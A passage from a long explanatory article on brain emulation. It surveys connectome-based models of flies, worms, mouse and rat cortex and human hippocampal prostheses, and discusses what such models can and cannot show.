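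To find the 734 numbers, the team trained the network on film clips to estimate how each part of the picture was moving, without using any recordings of neural activity. A second, smaller network translated the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion, and the training program adjusted both networks to reduce the error. The second network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. Without such a limit, a flexible enough add-on can perform the whole task and make the wiring irrelevant. Mineault thinks this has happened in some of the hobby projects.

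The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. For 32 of the cell types, biologists know whether the cells respond more strongly to light increasing or decreasing, and the typical answer across the versions was right for all 32. The versions also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as detectors of moving bright and dark edges. With random values instead of trained ones, the wiring alone still predicted responses to increasing and decreasing light well, but it predicted the direction of motion poorly.

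This method only works if someone can say what a circuit is for. Motion detection is a clear enough task, but nobody could write a training task for most of the human cortex.

### Why a good fit does not settle the values

T4c cells respond to upward motion in real flies. All 50 versions had the same wiring and the same task, but their T4c cells responded to upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in a third group. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the versions with the direction backwards did less than 0.4% worse than the correct ones. Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cells that inhibit T4c, also swapped their preferences for light and dark between the upward and downward versions. A measurement from any one of these cells would have shown which solution the fly uses.

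Different sets of values can produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. In Shiu's equations, for example, doubling both the strength of every synapse and the gap between rest and threshold leaves every neuron firing at exactly the same moments as before, so no one could distinguish the two models from recordings of their spikes. But a drug that raised the threshold by 2 mV would widen the gap by 29% in the original model and by 14% in the altered one, and the two would then behave differently.

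The classic study of degeneracy, *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004), modelled a circuit in the stomach of crabs and lobsters in which three groups of neurons fire in turn to produce a steady rhythm. It simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, each with its own combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations gave virtually indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits selected for closely similar timing, in which 7 of the 15 parameters still spread over more than 94% of their allowed range.

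Prinz and colleagues inferred that real animals may also differ greatly from each other in these values. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show how real ones are built. That is a fair objection to the claim about animals, but even if it holds, anyone building an emulation still cannot work back from a rhythm to the values that produced it.

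More recordings of the same kind may not help, because a circuit has far more adjustable properties than its output has features. Disturbing the circuit is more useful. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, circuits that seem identical in normal conditions can respond differently when a researcher injects current, and shifts in the rhythm's timing can reveal how strongly the cells are connected.

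Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much a few recordings add to a complete wiring map. They used pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network stands for the brain. The student network has the same connections but different cell and synapse properties, and is trained to reproduce the teacher's activity. The wiring was often not enough to determine the activity, even when both networks performed the same task. When the student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity came to agree with the teacher's. Their theory can also help identify which neurons to record first.

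This is probably the most encouraging result for animals whose brains are too large to record in full. But a student network of this kind differs from its teacher only in its parameter values. A model of a real brain may also lack gap junctions, neuropeptides or whole classes of receptor, and fitting it to a handful of recordings might produce wrong parameter values that compensate for what is missing.

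Rough measurements of synaptic strength would help as well. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to infer each network's activity from its wiring and its task. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the inferred activity correlated with the true activity at 0.85, but at 80% the correlation fell to 0.38. Real brains have sparse connections, which helps the modeller. Adding even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

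### Forty years of the worm

*C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate, because biologists have had its wiring map since 1986 and a laptop can handle the arithmetic. Yet nobody has produced an accepted emulation, which suggests that mapping the wiring was never the main obstacle.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have electrode recordings from only a small number of worm neurons, that the maps often miss gap junctions, and that 40% to 50% of the synapses can differ between two worms of the same age. They add that the worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which can carry signals between cells that share no synapse. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2022) activated single neurons with light and watched the others respond. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that the signals often took different routes from those the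 anatomy predicts, which Zanichelli and colleagues attribute to signalling outside synapses.

OpenWorm, an open-science project launched in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm, from ion channels to a moving body. Recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team borrowed values from related channels in other species. The model can crawl, but in the version the team described in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the body and not back. That version could not learn or find its way to food.

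BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that builds on OpenWorm, closes that loop. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five neurons against electrode recordings and assigned values to the rest by grouping them by function. They used a computer to search for synapse strengths and signs that would reproduce the correlations between neurons' activity in real worms. The signs did not have to match the known transmitters. The mean squared error in the correlations was 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does.

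That is progress, but the fit has the weakness that Prinz and colleagues identified. Many sets of synapses could produce the same correlations, and a search that may override known transmitters can easily settle on the wrong set. The model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and no neuropeptides, and it produces one kind of movement.

In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the worms' biology. The networks could predict about 20 steps ahead, at 0.7 seconds a step. The team estimated from scaling that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even if such a network succeeded, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it learns patterns of activity and not their causes.

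Haspel, Kording and many co-authors (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, propose measuring the causes instead. They want to find each worm neuron's input-output function, the rule that gives its response to any combination of inputs in any internal state. Researchers would activate neurons with light, singly and in combination, while recording all the others. The worm's 302 neurons form about 45,000 pairs and 4.5 million triples, and a hungry worm may respond differently from a fed one. Nobody can test every combination, so the team would need to choose the informative ones. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the work would take thousands of hours of experiments.

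The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* points out that the main tools already exist, since researchers can now control single worm neurons with light while imaging the others. If the project worked, it could avoid much of the guessing, because a modeller doesn't need to know whether one neuron affects another through a synapse, a gap junction or a peptide, as long as the measured effect is right in every condition that matters.

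### Learning to read function from structure

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, took part in the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report. He told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that the report was not really a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explicitly address system identification. By system identification he meant treating a piece of brain as a black box, deciding which input and output signals matter, and working out the function that turns inputs into outputs. His example was Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which models part of the brain's memory system at the level of spikes. Koene wanted to divide a whole brain into many small boxes of this kind and characterise each one, which would require both a wiring map and a great deal of recording from living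 tissue.

The history of worm research supports Koene. The fly results are more mixed, since Shiu's model worked surprisingly well with almost no recordings, though mainly in short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle. Koene also doubted that the worm is a good test, because most of its neurons do not spike and each does such a specialised job that he compared them to 302 separate brain regions. He thought the fly a much better guide to mammals.

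In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues accept that researchers have to measure function somewhere, but think most of this can be done in small animals. A team would record and perturb as many neurons as possible in a worm, fish or fly, then scan the same animal's brain with labels for important molecules. After repeating this in many animals, the team would learn a general rule that predicts how a cell or synapse behaves from its appearance and proteins. They would then apply the rule to a map of a mammal's brain.

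*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* combines wiring with perturbation data to estimate the effectome, a map of how strongly each neuron influences each other neuron. Its analysis suggests that fly brain activity breaks down into small, largely independent groups of neurons. This might make the measuring stage easier, because experimenters could study one group at a time.

A rule learned in small animals may not hold in mammals. A receptor protein probably opens in much the same way in a mouse as in a fish, so a rule based on molecules could transfer fairly well. A rule based on shape or synapse counts is more doubtful, because Minnick and colleagues found that a constant from one fly did not work properly even in another fly. Mineault adds that wiring drives function in flies, whereas much of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning. If learning has given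 two similar-looking synapses different strengths, the rule will need some visible trace of the difference, such as the number of receptors. An upload would depend on those traces more than any other emulation, because much of what makes a person's memories their own may lie in such differences.

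## What must replace the body?

A brain model with every synapse right would still do very little on its own. The neurons in Shiu's fly model stay silent until someone stimulates them, and even a more active model would have nothing to see and no muscles to move. Whoever runs the model has to provide what the animal's body did. Zanichelli and colleagues compare this to the job of a cochlear implant, which turns sound into signals the brain can use.

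A replacement body needs sensory encoding, which converts events in the world into activity in the right sensory neurons. The builder has to decide, for example, how many spikes a second a drop of sugar should cause in each taste neuron. Motor decoding converts spikes into forces at the joints. A physical model then calculates how those forces move a body with weight and feet that can slip. The body also affects the brain through its chemistry, so a full replacement would track hunger, hormones and other internal states.

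### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Its chief executive announced the result on X, and *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy". That number probably comes from earlier tests of Shiu's brain model, which had no body.

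Two days later Eon Systems published a much more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team, which includes Shiu, had combined existing parts. The brain is Shiu's model with Lappalainen's model of the motion-detecting circuits attached. The body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It runs in MuJoCo, a program that calculates forces and contacts.

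The system repeats four steps. It turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, translates the activity of a few output neurons into simple commands, and moves the body, which changes what the fly senses next. Brain and body exchange information every 15 ms, which is slow for neurons. In Shiu's model, a signal takes 1.8 ms to cross a synapse, so it could cross about eight in that interval, and a neuron firing 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes. Eon acknowledges that the interval may be too long for some behaviours.

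In a real fly, about 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. Eon's brain model has no nerve cord, so the team read the activity of a few descending neurons and passed it to controllers, separate programs that move the body. They took the walking controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies, from NeuroMechFly and changed them slightly.

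| Behaviour | What the connectome model contributes | What the added parts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forward | Activity in a neuron called oDN1, which sets the speed | The gait and the coordination of the legs |
| Turning towards food | Taste signals that reach two steering neurons, DNa01 and DNa02 | The amount of turning for a given firing rate, and the leg movements |
| Cleaning the antennae | Touch signals that reach the descending neurons for grooming | The rule that dust stimulates touch neurons, and the leg movements |
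| Eating | Taste signals that reach MN9, a motor neuron of the proboscis | The movement of the proboscis |
| Responding to sights | Very little so far | Visual activity from Lappalainen's model |
| Escaping | Neurons sensitive to approaching objects activate escape neurons | Nothing yet, so the virtual fly cannot flee |

The connectome model therefore helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but something outside the model produces the walking. Eon calls the visual input "decorative" because it so far has little influence on what the fly does.

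The company defends this design by comparing it to driving. Someone who knows the positions of a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict much of where it will go without simulating the combustion in its engine. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a way to predict where a fly will walk, but it doesn't support the claim of an upload, which depends on how the movement is produced. A fly also has far more controls than a car, and they don't work separately. Eon cites research showing that some descending neurons recruit many others, so a single neuron rarely controls a behaviour on its own.

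Eon's list of limitations covers most of the likely criticisms. The neurons are simplified, and learning, hormones and internal state are largely missing, so eating should not reduce the virtual fly's response to sugar. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, including how much a steering neuron's firing should turn the fly. They also write that the results do not prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

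The company's public statements were less consistent. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Andregg calls the model "a real uploaded animal". But in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu accepted that it was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told the same publication that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. He thought Eon had published too little to show whether its model was more accurate than a random network. The dispute led Carboncopies, in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026), to call for agreed standards for such claims.

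### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A virtual fly can walk without a fly's brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024) describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained on the behaviour of real flies. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, *The digital sphinx* (2026), by Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington, described a virtual fly that walks using a worm's wiring. They built this deliberately absurd model as a warning.

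They started with the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* and set the strength and sign of each connection much as Shiu's team had for the fly. For the body, they used a virtual fly with 42 actuators that turn the joints of its six legs and 148 sensors that measure the angles of the legs and body and how those angles change.

The team connected the fly's sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons by a random projection. Each neuron received an arbitrary mixture of the fly's signals, regardless of whether it detects touch, chemicals or something else in a real worm. A decoder then translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the legs. The decoder was an artificial neural network that passed its information through a layer of only 16 numbers.

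Brunton and colleagues trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The decoder scored well when the legs moved as they do in recordings of real walking flies. The training changed only the decoder, not the worm's connections or the random sensory links.

The virtual fly learned to walk with natural joint angles and leg coordination. The worm's neurons became active in a regular cycle, but only because the stepping legs kept sending them cyclic signals. This combination of worm neurons and fly body has no counterpart in nature. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons.

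The trick works because the decoder can make up for almost anything upstream of it. The sensors measure where each leg is in its stride. Random mixing scrambles this information but probably leaves much of it intact, and the worm network passes on a version that changes as the legs move. The decoder only has to learn which command should follow each scrambled pattern. Engineers do the same in reservoir computing, where they leave a complicated network untrained and train only the part that reads its activity. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

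Behaviour can be accurate even when the biology behind it is entirely wrong, so a video of a walking fly is very weak evidence about the fly's brain model. Even an accurate brain model in an accurate body would mean little if the links between them were wrong.

The criticism applies only partly to Eon's fly. Eon used neurons that biologists had already linked to turning, grooming and feeding, rather than training a decoder to extract walking from arbitrary neurons, and Shiu's earlier experiments support some of the pathways that lead to them. But the fly's gait is no better as evidence than the sphinx's, because a trained program produces the walking. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts, while Eon describes its controllers as trained by imitation. The two descriptions may be compatible, since Brunton and colleagues used reinforcement learning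 to train imitation.

*eLife* published the sphinx paper with its reviews in August 2026. The editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more analysis. One reviewer pointed out that the team had not tested its claim about random networks, and suggested shuffling the worm's connections or replacing the worm. The same reviewer thought the warning should cover any model with many adjustable values, not just those that use reinforcement learning, and that a short walk might be too easy a task to reveal much. Modellers who use reinforcement learning could also reply that the training stands in for the tuning a real nervous system undergoes as the animal develops, a defence the paper doesn't discuss.

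Two of the reviewers doubted that the model was as meaningless as its makers said. A worm crawls by sending rhythmic waves down its body, so its wiring may contain circuits that are good at producing rhythm, which walking also needs. One of the two reviewers suspected that the worm network would be much harder to train for a task such as navigating by sight.

That reviewer also asked how the team would have known the model was useless if they had used a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections. This objection is the hardest to answer, because most real projects are in that position. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers should check whether a randomly connected network can produce the same behaviour. The behaviour is evidence that the wiring contributes something only if the random network fails to produce it, and even then the contribution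 may not be the one the wiring makes in a fly.

### Doom, Beat Saber and the missing loop

Google Research announced the release of the male fly connectome in *A connectomics milestone* on 3 September 2026. Within days, hobbyists were using it to play video games, including Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). The software engineer Alex Wormuth described his Doom set-up in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and a program maps the resulting activity to the controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal.

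Mineault looked for these projects' source code and found that most of those he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. In some, the builder had trained a very flexible program on top of the connectome, much like the sphinx's decoder, so the learning took place outside the fly's wiring. Others used backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, to adjust the model through the connectome itself. Mineault thinks the connectome is "beside the point" in both cases. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it was overtrained on a single track, did not work on others and made little use of its visual input. Mineault still enjoyed the projects, and he assured readers who worried about tormented flies that nobody had uploaded a fly.

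Sight is a particular problem. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a technical page by the builder of a fly-controlled walking machine, traces the problem to the first stages of the visual system. Cells there use smoothly varying voltages in a real fly, but fall silent in a model made entirely of spiking neurons. The cells that should have carried visual signals onwards fired 0.9 times a second regardless of the camera's input.

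The builder calculated motion with ordinary image-processing software and fed the result into the fly's motion detectors, bypassing the silent stages. An approaching object then made the giant fibre, the escape neuron, fire at 132 spikes a second. The repair is sensible, but the replacement for the eye now also does the work of part of the brain. One advantage of the machine over the Doom and Mario set-ups is that its motion sensors feed back into the neurons that carry information about a fly's balance and the position of its legs.

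Another builder, Downes (2026), had a model of a fly brain play Pong, and it did not learn. In *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn*, Downes wonders whether fly brains are incapable of learning the game. The failure is hard to interpret because no neuron in a fly moves a paddle, so the builder has to choose one. A virtual fly body is a better test because biologists can find out which neurons control which muscles.

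A team at Janelia has started to build a model on that basis. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports that the researchers linked each of a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other receptors to their corresponding neurons. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons showed activity like that seen in living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn. This is much better evidence than a realistic gait, provided the team did not train the model on recordings from the same neurons.

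The rhythm of walking may not need a separate controller either. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated the nerve cord and activated its descending neurons to see which ones made the leg motor neurons fire rhythmically. DNg100, which biologists already knew as a command neuron for walking, had the strongest effect. By removing neurons from the simulation, the team narrowed the source of the rhythm to a three-cell circuit, with one inhibitory and two excitatory neurons.

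### How generic can the body be?

The map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in June 2026, gives the best evidence so far on how closely a nervous system depends on its own body. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) identifies most of the cell types that connect the nervous system to the rest of the fly, including its muscles, sense organs, gut and hormone-releasing sites. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, one of the researchers, compares the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat" (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

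To estimate how much one neuron influences another, the team simulated a steady signal spreading from the first neuron through the network. They weighted each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. For example, a connection that supplies 30 of a neuron's 300 synapses passes on a tenth of the signal, and two such connections in a row pass on a hundredth. The score is the logarithm of the signal that arrives, so each extra step lowers it by a fixed amount and it works as a measure of distance. The team calculated about 24 billion of these scores.

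Motor neurons, and the cells that control glands and internal organs, turned out to be influenced mainly by sensory neurons from the same part of the body. Sensors in the throat, for instance, mostly affect the throat's muscles. Longer connections up and down between the brain and the nerve cord join these local feedback loops. The brain regions involved in learning and navigation have only weak connections to the loops, and Wilson thinks they act more like supervisors than the immediate cause of most actions.

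The scores do not distinguish excitation from inhibition, so they cannot show whether a loop amplifies a movement or damps it. Only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides. Bates and colleagues say that the scores are no substitute for experiments.

If the loops work as the map suggests, a replacement body has to be fairly accurate wherever the model includes them. A leg that is too heavy, or a sensor that responds too late, would give the motor neurons the wrong feedback. Chemistry would matter too, because a single descending neuron often seems able to influence several body parts along with the glands or organs that support the movement. One group of neurons linked to escape includes cells whose hormones may help the fly draw on its energy stores, an effect they could not have in a simulated body without such stores.

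The same finding offers some support for Eon's approach. If the brain mostly supervises circuits that can run by themselves, a modeller interested only in the brain might replace the nerve cord and body with a competent controller and send it fairly simple commands. The brain would still need realistic signals in return, which about 1,800 neurons normally carry up from the nerve cord.

Zanichelli and colleagues give arguments for and against copying the original body when uploading a person. One argument for an accurate copy is that people's movements are tuned to their own limbs and muscles, partly through changes in the spinal cord. A pianist running in a body with longer fingers might play badly at first, and a scan of the brain alone would miss whatever the spinal cord had learned. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also affect mood, drives and temperament, so an upload without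 them might not feel or act like the original.

The case for a generic body rests on the view that long-term memory and personality are stored in the brain, while the body mostly causes temporary changes of state. People lose limbs, receive new organs or use cochlear implants and still remember their lives. The brain's orderly maps of the senses and muscles also give engineers a place to connect a substitute. On this view, a body is good enough if it gives the brain useful feedback and the brain can adapt to it.

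The medical examples are persuasive about limbs and sense organs, but less so about chemistry. A person with an artificial leg still has their own blood and hormones, and a hormone level that has been steady for decades is hardly a passing state. The argument also works only if the emulation can learn. People adjust to a new limb because their synapses change. A brain model with fixed synapses, like Shiu's, could not adapt to an unfamiliar body, so its builders would have to make the body fit the brain.

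## Can part of a brain run without the rest?

Modeling only one region means replacing the rest of the brain as well as the body. Cutting the region out removes most of the input that keeps its neurons close to firing. It also breaks feedback loops, in which the region's output affects other regions and their response comes back to it. Artificial noise can replace the average amount of missing input, but not the loops, because a returning signal depends on what the region has just done.

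Even the average is hard to get right. Take a group of neurons that fire $r$ times a second. Let $h$ be the drive from outside the group, $\theta$ the drive they need before they fire at all, and $w$ the strength of the group's effect on itself, counting excitation as positive and inhibition as negative. In a very simple model, a steady firing rate satisfies

$$r = w r + h - \theta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{h - \theta}{1 - w}$$

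as long as $h$ is greater than $\theta$ and $w$ is less than 1. With $w = 0.8$, $\theta = 10$ and $h = 11$, the neurons fire 5 times a second. If the outside drive falls by 10%, they go silent, and if it rises by 10%, they fire 10.5 times a second. Now suppose that $w$ consists of 2.0 units of excitation and 1.2 of inhibition. If the cut weakens the inhibition to 1.0, $w$ reaches 1 and activity grows until something else limits it. Real circuits are more complicated, but builders of detailed cortex models have run into both silence and runaway activity.

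### Detailed models of cortical tissue

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland began by modelling 0.29 cubic millimetres of the touch cortex of two-week-old rats, as described in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015). *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor about 140 times larger. A Japanese and American team simulated the entire cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, according to RIKEN's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). All three use compartment models, which represent each neuron's branches.

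| Model | What it covers | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram and colleagues | A block of rat touch cortex | 31,000 | 37 million | About 1,200 |
| Isbister and colleagues | Rat touch cortex without the whisker area | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | About 3,100 |
| Fugaku simulation | Whole mouse cortex | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | About 2,600 |

None of these models copies the wiring of a particular animal. Markram and colleagues recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain, but only 2,052 were clear enough to classify by shape, and they reconstructed 1,009 of those digitally. They filled the block with slightly varied copies of these shapes. A program then placed synapses where the branches of two neurons overlapped, within limits set by measured synapse counts. The model reproduced the results of a range of laboratory experiments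 without further tuning, which suggests that modellers can predict much of a circuit's average behaviour without measuring every part.

This method preserves almost nothing of an individual. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* used versions of the block based on five rats, but each rat contributed only the thickness of its cortical layers and the density of its cells. The versions did not keep any connections a rat had formed through experience.

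In Isbister and colleagues' first simulations of the larger model, no neurons fired. The team estimated that the synapses lost by leaving out the rest of the brain outnumbered those in the model by two to one, or by seven to one in a smaller version used for tuning. To compensate, they added a randomly fluctuating input to the body of every neuron. When all neurons received the same amount, either some groups fell silent while others became highly active, or the whole network fired in bursts together.

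They therefore set the average input separately for nine groups of neurons, sorted by layer and by whether they excite or inhibit their targets. A tenth number set the noise in the input. They adjusted only these ten numbers to make the network's activity realistic, because they had already fixed the properties of cells and synapses using measurements at that level. Fixing those properties first makes it harder to hide a mistake in one part of the model by changing another.

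Isbister and colleagues also had to decide what firing rates were realistic. Electrodes overestimate how often neurons fire by an unknown amount, so the team tried ten targets, from 10% to 100% of the recorded rates. A search program reached all ten after five rounds of short simulations, and later tests supported a target of about 30%. Across the settings, activity was stable in 59 simulations, but the setting with the most strongly correlated activity produced bursts that may resemble epilepsy.

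The artificial input seems to replace roughly what the missing synapses would have supplied, because groups that lacked more synapses needed more of it. To test the model, the team took spike times from recordings of the thalamus, a structure under the cortex that passes on sensory signals, and fed them into 5% to 15% of the incoming fibres. Each layer responded with close to the right timing, down to milliseconds. The recordings came from experiments on the whisker area, which the model leaves out, so they test general cortical behaviour rather than the exact region modelled.

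Such noise is a poor substitute for input from the rest of the brain. Each neuron receives independent fluctuations, while real brain regions send coordinated signals that change with what the animal is doing. The noise also enters at the cell body, bypassing the dendrites.

The Fugaku simulation includes 86 cortical areas and restores the connections between them. Its builders used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, which combine data from many mice. The computer took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time. He thought a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same computer.

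The mouse cortex contains only about 10 million of the brain's 70 million neurons. The cortex model has no thalamus or brainstem to respond to it, no neuromodulators, no plasticity and only rough sensory input. Arkhipov himself warned that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

RIKEN proposes using the simulation to watch how the damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spreads. The missing regions could make the epilepsy results hard to interpret. Isbister and colleagues produced bursts in a model of healthy cortex just by changing a few settings, so a burst in a simulated cortex could come from either the disease or a badly chosen replacement for the rest of the brain.

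### A twin of the mouse's visual cortex

Modellers can avoid the problem of missing input by fitting a model to recordings of brain activity. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were watching videos while free to run on a treadmill, then trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the video. This "digital twin" needs no artificial noise to stay active, because its parameters were fitted to activity that already included the effects of input from the thalamus and other regions.

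The twin has four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to work out what the mouse saw. Another takes its running speed and pupil size, which partly indicate how alert it was. A much larger part, the core, turns this information into a general description of the video. The last part calculates each neuron's response as a weighted sum of features in that description.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the other parts to new mice. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, adjusted so that 1 is the best score the neurons' own variability allows. With under 30 minutes of training data per mouse, models with the shared core had a median score above 0.65 in all four new mice. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an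 hour of data to do as well.

The twin also predicted responses to moving dots and other patterns, although it had trained only on natural videos. For neurons that responded strongly to lines at one angle, the twin typically estimated the preferred angle to within 4 degrees. These results apply to mice that were watching a screen with their heads held still. Removing running speed and pupil size, the twin's only information about the state of the rest of the brain, lowered accuracy by 2.8%. The loss might be greater in a mouse that was making decisions or moving freely.

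By the definitions used earlier, the twin is a simulation. Its model neurons don't connect to each other, so deleting one would have no effect on the rest, whereas silencing a real neuron can change the activity of its targets. Most of the model was also fitted to data from other mice. Only the eye and behaviour parts, and each neuron's position in the visual scene and 512 weights, are specific to the individual mouse.

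Those weights do contain some information about the real tissue. The team applied the method to the mouse whose visual cortex researchers later mapped in the MICrONS project. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that experimenters first filmed an estimated 75,909 of the mouse's neurons in 14 sessions. They then scanned about a cubic millimetre of the tissue with an electron microscope. The scan captured more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. A separate program used the twin's weights to sort neurons into 11 anatomical types and was right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. The weights also helped predict which neurons connect, even after accounting for how close the neurons were, although the twin had never used any anatomical data.

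The map and the twin together contain more information about one animal's cortex than any of the tissue models do. To turn them into an emulation, someone would still have to replace the missing inputs. Many axons enter the block from outside, and the map cannot show which neurons they come from or what those neurons were doing.

### Whole heads without neurons

A set of 6,986 personalised "brain twins" from November 2026 takes nearly the opposite approach. Each one models one person's whole brain as 90 regions, with no neurons. In models of this type, a few equations usually describe each region's average activity. The modeller estimates how strongly the regions connect from an MRI scan that tracks water moving along nerve fibres, then adjusts a few remaining numbers until the simulated activity resembles a recording from the same person.

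Since no large region is missing, feedback between regions can work, but each region stands for hundreds of millions of neurons. Ninety regions form 4,005 pairs, so a twin's wiring takes up at most a few thousand numbers, while a human brain has at least a hundred trillion synapses. Those numbers may capture how one person's large-scale activity differs from another's, which could be useful in planning treatment for epilepsy, for example. They can't contain anyone's memories, and two people who speak different languages could have identical models.

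### A partial model inside a living brain

If the rest of the brain is still there, it can supply the inputs that an emulated part needs. The artificial hippocampus that Koene cited as an example of system identification works this way. The hippocampus, deep in each side of the brain, is essential for forming new memories of events. Within it, signals pass from an area called CA3 to another called CA1. Ted Berger and others built a model that predicts the spikes of CA1 neurons from recent spikes in CA3. The model includes the effects of pairs of spikes as well as single ones, but not the shape or chemistry of the cells.

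*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the model in a small group of epilepsy patients, whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. Patients saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded CA3 and CA1 during the task and fitted the model to each patient. In later trials, they stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model predicted while the patient was looking at the image to be remembered, and performance improved by 37%. In a second test, patients had to recognise images they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved performance by 35%.

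A later trial with 14 patients gave more mixed results. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) derived stimulation patterns for particular categories of image, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. In patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed significantly in 37.9% of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

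The model can be this simple because the patient's brain performs most of the steps in forming and using a memory. The eyes and visual cortex process the image, and CA3 supplies realistic input. Neuromodulators keep the tissue in a waking state. After the stimulation, the patient's synapses change to store the memory, and other regions later use it to choose an answer. If the same model ran alone on a computer, it would receive no input from images and could not store a memory.

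Connecting a model to a living brain also allows a test that isolated models lack, which is whether the patient remembers the image. But the test is indirect, because the electrodes record only a small sample of the hippocampus's millions of neurons and each pulse affects many cells near the tip. Better memory shows that the stimulation helped, but it doesn't show that the model reproduces how CA1 works. The hippocampus also remained in place and active during these trials, so they fall well short of the thought experiments in which engineers replace a brain piece by piece.

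### Islands of awareness

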